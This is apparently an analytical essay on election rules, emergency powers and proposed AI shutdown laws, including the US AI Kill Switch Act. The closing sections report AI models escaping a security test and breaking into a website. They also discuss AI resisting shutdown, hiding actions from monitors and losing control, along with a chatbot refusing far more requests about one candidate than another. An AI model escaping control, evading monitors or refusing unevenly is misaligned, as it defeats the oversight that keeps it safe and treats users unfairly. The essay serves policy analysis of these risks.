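The largest gap in Brazil's rules is the exemption for private messages whose recipients have consented. Erick Beyruth, a researcher at PUC São Paulo, told The Rio Times that the wording suggests electoral law does not apply to private messaging at all. Brazilian campaigns rely heavily on WhatsApp, so a forgery can spread widely before it appears anywhere the rules apply.

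### The election of October 2026

Jair Bolsonaro was under house arrest and barred from public communication when his party met in July to nominate his son Flávio for president. He appeared anyway, as an AI avatar that explicitly identified itself as a simulation (Stanciuc, *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*, 2026). Lula's coalition asked the electoral court, the TSE, to punish the campaign. On 1 September the judges declined by four votes to three (TVT News, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro*, 2026). AI material now counts as a banned deepfake only if it is electoral propaganda and realistic enough to pass for a real recording (Meio News, *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular*, 2026). The majority thought that a video shown at a party convention was not electoral propaganda.

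The majority was right that the avatar deceived nobody. Whether it let Bolsonaro evade the terms of his house arrest is a separate question for the Supreme Court, and Moraes has warned that it might have. But the electoral court took two and a half years after banning deepfakes to settle what counts as one, and did so only a month before the vote. More than 50 lawsuits depended on that definition, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Until then, candidates risked losing office under a ban whose limits the judges themselves disputed.

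Campaigns used the courts heavily. By 21 October the presidential race had produced 804 lawsuits about technology, compared with 325 in 2022, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde e contabiliza mais de 800 ações* (2026). Twelve slower cases allege abuse of power and could remove a politician from office, but lawyers for the campaigns expect rulings closer to the 2030 election. By then the winner's term would be nearly over, so this penalty, the heaviest available, would mainly bar someone from standing again.

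In one dispute, Lula's coalition complained that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was limiting the reach of its posts and mishandling its adverts. The judges issued 17 orders that applied until the end of the run-off. According to the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), Meta had to stop reducing the reach of political posts except where the law allowed it, and have people review automatic restrictions on the campaigns' advertising accounts. It also had to finish investigating 255 allegedly inauthentic profiles and make its chatbot, Meta AI, apply the same criterion to both candidates. Meta's own data showed that the chatbot had been refusing 24.7 per cent of requests about one candidate and 98.1 per cent about the other.

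In November the judges fined Meta 7.5 million reais for complying late and only in part. The money goes to the fund that finances all the parties, not to Lula's party, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026). The judges could not establish that Meta had meant to favour anyone, because the fast procedure does not allow expert evidence.

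This case is the best argument in Brazil for structural rules, because anyone can see the gap between 24.7 and 98.1 per cent without deciding whether any of the chatbot's answers were true. The gap still needs explaining, since people may have asked different kinds of question about the two men, and only an expert examination could show whether they did.

Lula trailed in the first round but won the run-off on 25 October by 51.79 per cent to 48.21, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Flávio Bolsonaro asked for the result to be annulled after a last-minute decision to extend voting by two hours led to chaos at some polling places (PBS News, *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results*, 2026). His demand is therefore not good evidence of a backlash against the AI rules.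 The TSE's president in 2026, Kássio Nunes Marques, is a Jair Bolsonaro appointee, which makes it harder to portray the court as Lula's instrument. In his victory speech Lula called for stronger digital regulation. He may be right, but a president whose coalition has just won a case against a platform should not write it without the opposition.

### The EU's platform and advertising rules

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Each must assess every year what risks its service creates, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable measures against them. Independent auditors check whether they comply, and approved researchers can get access to data. The European Commission enforces these duties, as in its unfinished case against TikTok over Romania's presidential election.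 In guidelines of April 2024, it advised platforms to set up a team for each election, label AI-generated material and design their recommendation systems to limit the spread of deceptive posts. Platforms may choose other measures if they can show that these are equally effective.

De Gregorio and Pollicino, in *The European Constitutional Way to Address Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the EU has a distinct constitutional model because it regulates how material circulates and leaves rules on what people may say to its member states. The law makes this distinction, but an official can blur it. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act, wrote to Elon Musk shortly before he interviewed Donald Trump on X, reminding him of his duty to limit harmful content. The Commission said it had not agreed the letter's timing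 or wording, and Breton resigned a month later.

The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping an inadequate archive of adverts and obstructing researchers. None of these findings required anybody to judge the content of a post. The American government still called the fine censorship, and later that month it barred Breton and four European campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States.

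A separate 2024 regulation, fully applicable since 10 October 2025, covers paid political messages. Each advert must carry a label and a notice saying who paid, how much, and which election or law it concerns. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people provided and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising, and may not profile them by ethnicity, religion or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote. The regulation is structural because it leaves parties free to say what they like, and it resembles the publicity requirement that the research on tailored messages supports.

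In response, Google announced in November 2024, and Meta in July 2025, that they would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before the rules took effect. Both complained of legal uncertainty and a very wide definition of political advertising, which covers campaigns about legislation as well as elections and so might include a charity's adverts on climate policy. The law was meant to make political adverts visible, but it helped to remove them from the two largest sellers of online advertising in Europe.

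There is little European evidence so far on who gained or lost, but two American studies give some guidance. Hunt Allcott and colleagues removed political adverts from the feeds of about 60,000 Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election, and found no detectable effect on their political knowledge, turnout or opinion of the candidates. The average European voter has therefore probably lost little. Erika Franklin Fowler and colleagues found in 2021 that a much wider range of candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, especially in minor races. Little-known challengers have therefore lost something useful, and politicians with large followings have gained by comparison. Some powerful parties have lost out too, since Fidesz, which governed Hungary when the rules took effect, had been among the EU's biggest buyers of political adverts.

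Hidden political advertising may also have grown. TikTok has banned political adverts since 2019, and Georgescu's backers in Romania paid influencers instead. The EU regulation also covers paid influencers, but authorities can enforce it only if somebody discovers the payment.

The European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in November 2025, is mostly a plan to coordinate existing work. It proposes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where member states can choose to share warnings about foreign interference, and a network of independent fact-checkers. It also promises a protocol for responding to large online operations and updated guidance on elections under the Digital Services Act. The new centre cannot order anyone to remove anything, which weakens the claim by some critics on the right that the plan is a censorship scheme. The plan's weakness is that a government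 that benefits from foreign interference can decline to take part, and would have good reason to do so.

### Taiwan's volunteers and their limits

Taiwan was under martial law for almost four decades, until 1987, and its citizens distrust official judgments about truth. Volunteers and journalists took on fact-checking instead. People who receive a doubtful message on LINE, Taiwan's main messaging app, can forward it to a chatbot run by a group called Cofacts. If volunteers have already answered the claim, the chatbot sends back their reply. The Taiwan FactCheck Center, founded by two journalism and media groups in 2018, publishes longer investigations. Cofacts can respond to claims in private chats, which Brazilian and South Korean officials cannot reach, and it does so without surveillance because recipients choose what to share.

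Fact-checkers did well in Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024 when they quickly answered videos alleging fraud in the count. They struggled more with an anonymous e-book of about 300 pages that made lurid accusations against the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, because AI-generated presenters recited parts of it in many videos. Volunteers can refute the book, but each new video reaches people who have not seen the refutation, and only people who are already suspicious will forward it to a fact-checking chatbot.

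In *From Content to Structure in Democratic Self-Defense*, You-Hao Lai (2026) concludes that these efforts are no longer enough to counter a hostile state. Lai, a Taiwanese legal scholar, thinks research on militant democracy has focused too much on domestic enemies, although Loewenstein included foreign subversion among the dangers a democracy must counter. A foreign government is harder to reach than a domestic party because it has immunity in other countries' courts and is unaffected when its local helpers are punished. Lai also rejects answering propaganda with more speech, because a state can flood the debate until people stop paying attention.

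Under Lai's proposal, privacy law would restrict the collection and export of the personal data that propagandists use to target people. AI developers would have to meet safety standards and prevent misuse. Platforms would have to find and limit coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning networks of accounts that hide who runs them, and trace covert foreign money behind it. Companies controlled by authoritarian governments would face stricter duties in return for market access. Lai claims that such rules ease the conflict with free speech, but accepts that they do not remove it and must be proportionate and subject to judicial review.

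Taiwan's experience suggests that the public will not always distinguish platform regulation from censorship. In 2022 its communications regulator drafted a law on online platforms, modelled partly on the Digital Services Act. Most of the draft concerned transparency and procedure, but it would also have let government agencies have warnings attached to posts they considered false. People objected so strongly to that part that the regulator shelved the whole draft. In December 2025 the government blocked Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app with about three million Taiwanese users, for a year. The government cited fraud and the company's failure to cooperate, but the opposition called the block censorship.

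### Who counts as inauthentic

Lai's claim is largely right about data protection and transparency, which apply to every campaign whatever its message. It is weaker about coordinated behaviour, because campaigning is itself coordinated. In February 2020 Twitter suspended 70 accounts that were posting identical messages for Michael Bloomberg, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for US president. The accounts were run by real people whom his campaign was paying to support him. Whether that was manipulation or ordinary canvassing depends on what one thinks voters are entitled to know, and Twitter made that judgement alone. TikTok faced the same difficulty with Georgescu's supporters in Romania.

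Someone therefore has to judge, either the company, which owes voters no explanation, or a regulator, which answers to politicians. A sensible rule would let platforms act first, using published criteria about conduct, such as one operator posing as many people, and give account holders a quick appeal to an independent body. That body would decide who controls an account, a question that evidence can settle, and would have no reason to consider whether the account's posts were true.

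The harder problem is that people cannot easily prove they are real without revealing who they are. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of one internet company. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in 2012, finding no clear drop in illegal posts. Brazil gives anonymous speech less protection. Its constitution guarantees free expression but forbids anonymity, and the 2026 resolution protects the opinions of an "identified or identifiable" voter. An official who exposes corruption under a false name gets less protection there than a party that lies under its own name. However, the resolution lets a court remove a fake or unattributed profile only for repeated offences or falsehoods, and only after hearing a defence.

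Researchers have proposed digital credentials that would prove an account belongs to a real person without revealing who. These would hinder swarms of AI accounts while keeping whistleblowers anonymous, but they would do nothing about real people who take secret payments.

### Content rules and structural rules on the four tests

Content rules exclude people only by silencing particular speakers, apart from Brazil's penalty of losing office. Structural rules can exclude whole groups without naming them. Identity checks exclude people who are afraid to give their names, and the EU's advertising regulation may have excluded small parties once Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads there.

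Errors are easier to avoid under structural rules because these depend on facts an investigator can check, such as who paid for an advert or how often a chatbot refused to answer. By contrast, the TSE's judges split four to three over an avatar that openly called itself a simulation. Even the court's better distinctions are hard to apply. In August 2026 it distinguished political criticism in AI-made material, which is lawful, from false claims that a candidate did something specific, but a satirist's exaggeration can look like either.

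Structural rules reduce backlash less than Lai hopes. X's users, Taiwan's opposition and the American government all denounced measures that had little to do with whether any post was true. Structural rules are still easier to defend, because supporters can point to an undisclosed payment or a missing archive, and because the same rules apply to their own side.

Structural rules need most care in guarding against misuse. An author usually notices when a court orders a post removed and can complain, but if a platform quietly lowers the reach of a thousand accounts to satisfy a regulator, their owners may never find out. A government that wanted to silence its critics would prefer the second method. The Digital Services Act partly guards against this by requiring platforms to tell users that they have restricted a post's visibility, and why. Brazil's judges asked Meta for similar information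 about the campaigns, but part of what they received was in a foreign language or too general to check.

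## What emergency powers have done to democracies

Most of the defences described so far went through a judge or followed a law that named the forbidden conduct in advance. Some American and British legislators want powers to shut down AI systems that would let the government act first and justify itself later. Emergency powers work that way, letting an executive act faster and with fewer checks than usual once a crisis has been declared or determined to exist. Governments have used them since antiquity, often against real dangers, and have often kept them after the danger passed.

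### The Roman dictatorship

When invasion or revolt threatened the Roman Republic, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who ran the government, to appoint a dictator. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) describes the rules. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist the request unless the danger was serious. The dictator served for at most six months, with no extension. He commanded the army and held the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money, could not hear civil cases and could not start an offensive war. The Romans appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none outstayed his term.

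Under these rules, the person who declared the emergency never gained the power, and everyone knew when that power would end. The arrangement collapsed once generals had armies loyal to them personally. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after more than a century without a dictator, and took it with no time limit. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both men had already won a civil war, so rules about terms of office could not stop them.

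Ackerman thinks the Roman model would not suit a modern state. Consuls changed every year, but voters now choose experienced politicians to lead them, and it would be odd to replace those leaders just as a crisis began. Most modern constitutions give emergency powers to the people already in office, so those powers need a different check.

### Weimar's Article 48

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution had none of the Roman safeguards. The president could take whatever measures were needed to restore public order, use the army and suspend seven basic rights. The president also decided whether public order was in danger, and the measures had no end date. The main check was that the Reichstag, the parliament, could demand their repeal.

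Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the Weimar Republic's first president, used the emergency powers in Article 48 of its constitution more than a hundred times, partly to put down armed uprisings, and the republic survived. His successor, Hindenburg, used them to bypass the Reichstag. When it rejected the government's budget in July 1930, he enacted the budget by decree. The Reichstag voted to repeal the decree, as it was entitled to do. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag under a different article and reissued the budget. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

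In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while President Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees. One of them removed the elected government of Prussia, the state where most Germans lived. On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag building burned, he suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly "until further notice", and the suspension lasted until 1945. The republic's president had some of the strongest emergency powers in Europe, and Hitler benefited from them within a month of becoming chancellor. This counts against Loewenstein's view that the republic fell because it was too timid.

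### Schmitt's challenge

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who defended the Prussian decree in court and later joined the Nazi party, thought that no constitution could have prevented this. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in 1922. He argued that laws depend on normal conditions. Legislators cannot foresee what form an emergency will take or how to end it, so a constitution can at most specify who may act. He concluded that whoever decides that an emergency exists, and what to do about it, is the real ruler, whatever powers the constitution gives parliaments and courts.

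Schmitt is largely right that a constitution cannot foresee every emergency and can at most specify who may act, but it does not follow that law cannot limit emergency power. A constitution that specifies who may act can also require that one body declare the emergency and another act, and that the power end after six months, even if nobody can foresee the crisis. The Romans kept to such rules for three centuries, through some very dangerous wars. Schmitt is right that the rules hold only while people with guns obey them, but the same is true of election results.

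After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American law professors Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet proposed a different solution. They warned that if judges stretch the law to permit harsh measures, the precedents remain after the crisis. They suggested that officials should instead break the law openly when they must, and let the public decide later whether to forgive or punish them. Ackerman objects that officials who have treated lawbreaking as a virtue during a panic have every reason to prolong it.

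Ackerman replies to Schmitt that terrorism does not threaten the existence of an established democracy. He argues that emergency powers should reassure a frightened public and prevent a second attack, both of which are short-term tasks. His argument is persuasive about terrorism, but it does not cover a threat that could end democracy, such as a group using AI to seize power. The Roman rules are a better answer to Schmitt for that kind of threat.

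### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) ran what they describe as the first statistical test of the link between states of emergency and democratic erosion. Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, they found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If, for example, three democracies in 100 started to erode in an ordinary year, nearly five in 100 would do so in a year of emergency, and most would still not erode.

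It is much harder to show that the emergencies caused the erosion. Governments declare them during coups, insurgencies and economic collapses, and Peltz notes in *The abuse of emergency provisions* that the crisis usually comes first, so democracy might have eroded anyway. Rulers who already plan to entrench themselves are also more likely to declare an emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorism does more damage by prompting states to build up their security forces and by encouraging populist politics than by leading to the use of emergency powers.

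Turkey fits every one of these explanations. Soldiers did attempt a coup in July 2016. Erdoğan's government then ruled under a state of emergency for two years, during which it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree and held the referendum that greatly enlarged the president's powers. But Erdoğan had been jailing journalists and weakening the courts before the coup attempt. The emergency probably helped him concentrate power more quickly and easily, but he might have done so without it.

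Counting declarations also misses governments that take similar powers without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government under Narendra Modi issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. The institute dates the start of Hungary's decline to 2010, ten years before parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree during the pandemic with no end date. Orbán gave up that first mandate within three months but soon had another, and in 2022 he cited the war in Ukraine instead of the pandemic to justify keeping such powers.

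A better method is to compare the rules themselves, which governments usually inherit. Rooney (2019), in *Emergency powers in democratic states*, catalogued the formal emergency rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored constitutions by how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it gains. They then studied natural disasters, because governments do not cause them. The more power a constitution gave the executive, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. They had expected the opposite, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Alternatively, countries with overly powerful presidents may also have worse hospitals and building inspectors, and the statistics may not fully account for that.

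The Covid-19 pandemic was a useful test because it reached almost every country within weeks, not just those prone to crises. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks experts to rate the world's political systems, tracked emergency measures in 144 countries. It looked for violations of democratic standards, such as measures without a time limit, restrictions on the media and the sidelining of parliament. V-Dem reported in 2021 that nine democracies had committed major violations and 23 moderate ones, while most had acted responsibly. It also found no sign that countries that broke those standards had fewer deaths.

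Emergency powers do not reliably ruin democracies. They are most dangerous when a government already wants to escape its checks, and a legislature writing such a power cannot know whether a future government will. Governments that ignored parliament and the press during the pandemic did not get better results, so they cannot use effectiveness as an excuse.

### Fifty years of the National Emergencies Act

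The United States has remained a democracy through dozens of emergencies, though its presidents have not ended most of them. According to Becky Little on History.com, a Senate committee found in 1973 that four old emergencies were still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the four, required presidents to announce new emergencies publicly, and made each one lapse after a year unless the president renewed it.

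The US National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency or list the powers that a declaration unlocks. Those powers are scattered across other laws, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out that one of them concerns the disposal of rubbish at sea. The most used of these laws is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block property and trade to deal with a foreign threat.

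Going by the dates in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, at least 45 emergencies were in force in June 2026. The oldest was declared in November 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis. Another, declared in 2018, concerns foreign interference in American elections, and the president renewed it in August 2025. The threat is real, but after seven years it was hardly sudden, and Congress could have passed an ordinary law to address it. Presidents also treat the annual renewal deadline casually. In 2018 one Iranian emergency technically lapsed, and the president renewed it two months late.

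*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) finds surprisingly little abuse of US presidents' emergency powers before 2019, apart from some uses of the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The other declarations responded to sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. In 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall, although nothing sudden had happened at the border. Presidents had declared about seven emergencies per four-year term since 1981, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists nine from the first seven months of Trump's second term.

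Congress can rarely end an emergency against the president's wishes. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 allowed the two chambers to end one without the president's approval, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated case that Congress cannot overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress amended the Act accordingly, so presidents can now veto a resolution that ends their own emergency, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers. When Trump vetoed a resolution to end the border emergency in 2019, the House voted to override him by 248 to 181, which was 38 votes short. Congress has ended only one emergency on the Brennan Center's list, the one over Covid-19, and President Biden signed that resolution.

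Party leaders can also prevent a vote. The Act sets deadlines for considering such resolutions, so in 2025 the Republican leadership had the House declare that the coming days would not count toward them. They did it again in September, as Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) describes. After that block expired, the House voted 219 to 211 on 11 February 2026 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, according to PBS's *House rebukes Trump's tariffs on Canada, passes SAVE Act* (2026). Overriding a veto would have taken 287 of the 430 votes cast. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* treats the vote as an example of why Congress struggles to constrain presidents.

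### The tariff ruling

Nine days later, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs by six votes to three. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, and had used the 1977 law to tax imports from almost every country, at one point charging 145 per cent on most Chinese goods. The law lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, but the majority held that this does not include taxing them. None of the nine verbs in the relevant clause is about raising money, and the government could not name another American law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

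The government had argued that a tariff is milder than the import ban that the law plainly allows. The majority replied that a tax is a different kind of power, which the constitution gives to Congress. Three of the six judges in the majority also thought that courts should require clear wording before concluding that Congress has handed over so much power, including in emergency laws. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for those three, quoted a warning from 1952 that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

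The Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs limits what presidents may do in an emergency, but not their freedom to declare one. The justices did not decide whether a decades-long trade deficit was an emergency, and the government maintained that no court could decide this. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own rulings, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided the case (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). A month after the ruling, Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency.

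Still, the case is good evidence that judges will enforce a limit when legislators list the powers one by one. The Court contrasted the 1977 law with an older trade law that lets presidents take whatever action they deem necessary. It had upheld import fees under that older law in 1976. Whether courts can restrain an emergency power may therefore depend on how legislators worded the law years earlier.

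### A rising majority for renewal

*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) and *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) call for Congress to restore limits on emergency powers. A bill that Senator Mike Lee first introduced in 2019 would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Presidents would then need a majority in Congress to continue an emergency, whereas their opponents now need two thirds to end one.

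Ackerman's 2004 proposal is stricter. The executive could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet and vote, which he puts at one week if in session and at most two weeks if not. After that, the emergency would need approval by a simple majority, and each renewal would need a larger majority than the last. He calls this the "supermajoritarian escalator". The table applies it to the full 435-member House of Representatives.

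| Period | Share needed | Votes needed | Members who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | None | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Majority | 218 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 175 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 131 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 348 | 88 |

If a president declared an emergency on 1 January, with the House sitting and the first approval lasting two months, the president would need 218 House votes by 8 January, 261 by 8 March, 305 by 8 May and 348 by 8 July. A year after Trump declared the Canadian emergency, 211 members supported it, too few to pass even the first of these votes. Members might have voted differently under these rules, since many Republicans knew that their votes would change nothing.

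Ackerman gives several reasons for raising the threshold. Detention without the usual evidence does more harm the longer it lasts. A governing party can campaign on the emergency, so the opposition should be able to end it. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers gently. The scheme also suits cautious legislators, who can support the emergency while the public is frightened and vote against it a few months later without looking weak. Ackerman would also let the opposition control the committees that oversee the emergency, and would compensate innocent detainees.

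Under Ackerman's rule, a minority could end an emergency while the danger continued, and that minority might itself be the source of the danger. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis held 230 of the Reichstag's 608 seats. They could have ended any emergency measure against their own militia once renewing it required 70 per cent of the vote. Germany's AfD, with 152 of 630 seats, could do the same today once renewal required 80 per cent.

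This drawback is real but smaller than it appears. When an emergency lapses, the government keeps its ordinary powers, and an ordinary majority can pass a permanent law against militias. The escalator only forces a government to address a lasting problem through normal legislation, with hearings and full court review. But Ackerman admits that no legal design would protect liberties in a country attacked continually for years.

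French experience suggests that legislators should base the percentages required to extend emergency powers on all members, not just those who vote. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the government could act alone for only 12 days before it needed parliament's approval. The National Assembly granted the first extension by 551 votes to 6 and the sixth, in July 2017, by 137 to 13. The 137 votes in favour were 91 per cent of those cast, enough for Ackerman's highest step, but they came from only 24 per cent of the assembly's 577 members.

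### What makes a sunset clause work

The general case for sunset clauses is that legislators know least when they grant an emergency power. They are frightened, they have to rely on what the government tells them, and they cannot predict who will hold the power later. An end date makes them reconsider the power with better information. It also means supporters have to win a vote to keep the power, instead of opponents having to win one to remove it. Courts can stop some misuse, as the tariff ruling did, but only after somebody sues, and that case took a year. An end date limits the damage even when nobody sues.

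Whether a sunset clause works depends on who can renew the power. The American emergencies all expire after a year unless renewed, but the president who uses the powers also renews them, so the deadline has become a formality. Bismarck's law against the socialists ended because the Reichstag refused to extend it. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament until 1937. By then every member of the Reichstag owed his seat to Hitler, and they renewed the act.

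Governments can also move emergency powers into permanent law before they expire. France ended its state of emergency on 1 November 2017, two days after enacting a counter-terrorism law that made milder versions of several of the powers permanent. A sunset clause works only if the government cannot do the same thing under another law. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired after two years and required a vote every six months, but ministers imposed the lockdowns mostly under a 1984 public health law, which had neither limit.

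An end date for emergency powers does not undo what a government did with them. Most of the people Turkey's government dismissed by decree did not get their jobs back when the emergency ended in July 2018. In France, police used powers granted against terrorism to put 24 climate activists under house arrest during the Paris climate summit, which ended long before parliament next voted on the emergency. To guard against such acts, legislators have to limit the powers themselves by listing what the executive may do, keeping elections and the press out of its reach, and giving anyone affected a hearing before a judge within days.

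## Powers to shut down AI systems: the American and British proposals

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Within days, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. British MPs had proposed a similar power in June, and peers took it up in September. Millions of people now use AI systems to look things up, write and argue, so an order to switch one off would also affect its users.

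### The case for an off switch

An AI agent that has broken into other people's computers can do a great deal of damage before a court meets. Britain's Cabinet Office warned in October, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments have prepared for. The company running the agent may also be slow to stop it, because switching off a popular product costs money and the company's engineers may not agree at first that the product is to blame.

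American officials have no law designed for shutting down AI systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, notes that developers of the most powerful models are not currently required to be able to stop them. It adds that the Department of Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were so good at hacking. In the House of Commons, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah described a narrower measure, the withdrawal of foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

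The best argument for the bill is that a law written for the purpose lets legislators decide in advance who should check officials and when the power should end. When officials stretch a law meant for something else, nobody has settled those questions. This argument should appeal even to people who distrust the government that would use the power.

The bill would require companies to keep a working off switch and would let the government order them to use it. The duty to keep a switch is easy to defend, because it takes nothing away from voters and a careful company would want one anyway. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August that any organisation using AI agents should be able to "pull the plug" on them quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of American voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Mark Beall,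 president of the AI Policy Network, compares the switch to brakes, which are the reason cars can go fast. But neither the poll nor the comparison shows that the government should be able to order a shutdown.

The government's power to give orders matters only when a company refuses to act, acts too slowly or cannot see the damage its system is doing elsewhere. A shutdown order is easier to reverse than most measures to defend democracy, because a company can switch a model back on if the order is lifted, while a party banned from an election cannot go back and stand in it.

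### Whom the American bill covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others online and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

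These thresholds limit the bill to a handful of firms, which suits the danger its sponsors had in mind. But the bill would not cover a group that downloads a powerful model and runs it on its own machines, because the group sells nothing. It arguably would not cover a leading lab that kept its strongest model for its own staff either, since it applies to systems that a company makes available to outsiders. Anyone who hoped to seize power with AI would probably prefer one of these arrangements.

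The thresholds are also provisional. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, the Secretary must update the definitions of the companies and systems it covers, considering the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities, national security and any other factor the Secretary thinks relevant. Regular updates make sense because a given amount of computing gets cheaper every year. But the bill sets no minimum size, so a Secretary could, without asking Congress, extend it to a small company that had annoyed the government. A court might strike down a rule clearly aimed at one firm. The Secretary could not change the definition of an incident, which Congress would set in the law.

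### What counts as an incident

The bill's most important limit is that the Secretary may give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The emergency clause therefore does not cover a model merely because it is dangerous, although POLITICO described the bill as giving the government power over models it "deems too dangerous". Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the action against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the bill would not have authorised that action if the only objection to the models was how well they could hack.

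| Covered incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | At least ten deaths or $100 million in damage |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None |

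Only one of these four incidents requires anybody to suffer harm. The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system that defies instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to the files that contain it, but these do not limit the definition. Chatbots often do things their developers did not intend, from flattering users to refusing harmless requests, and a Secretary could describe many of these as pursuing an unintended goal. If an American chatbot refused far more requests about one presidential candidate than about the other, as Meta's did in Brazil, a Secretary could call that a loss of control, provided the developer had not intended it.

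Deliberate subversion mostly falls outside the bill's definition of an incident. Suppose the owner of an AI company secretly told its chatbot to argue for one candidate, much as Velez and colleagues did with basic income in their experiment. The chatbot would be doing what its developer intended, so there would be no incident unless it also hid something from a monitor. The same would be true if a faction used an obedient AI system in a coup. Because the bill is meant to protect people from AI that disobeys its owners, it would miss most cloned voices, fake citizens and hidden persuasion, which usually come from AI that follows its owners' instructions.

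The bill might not even cover the incident that prompted it. Its definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test, as FindLaw notes. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. It would probably win, but Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only tests that stay inside that environment.

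### What the Secretary may order

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of the officials consulted could block an order, and the president can dismiss all four.

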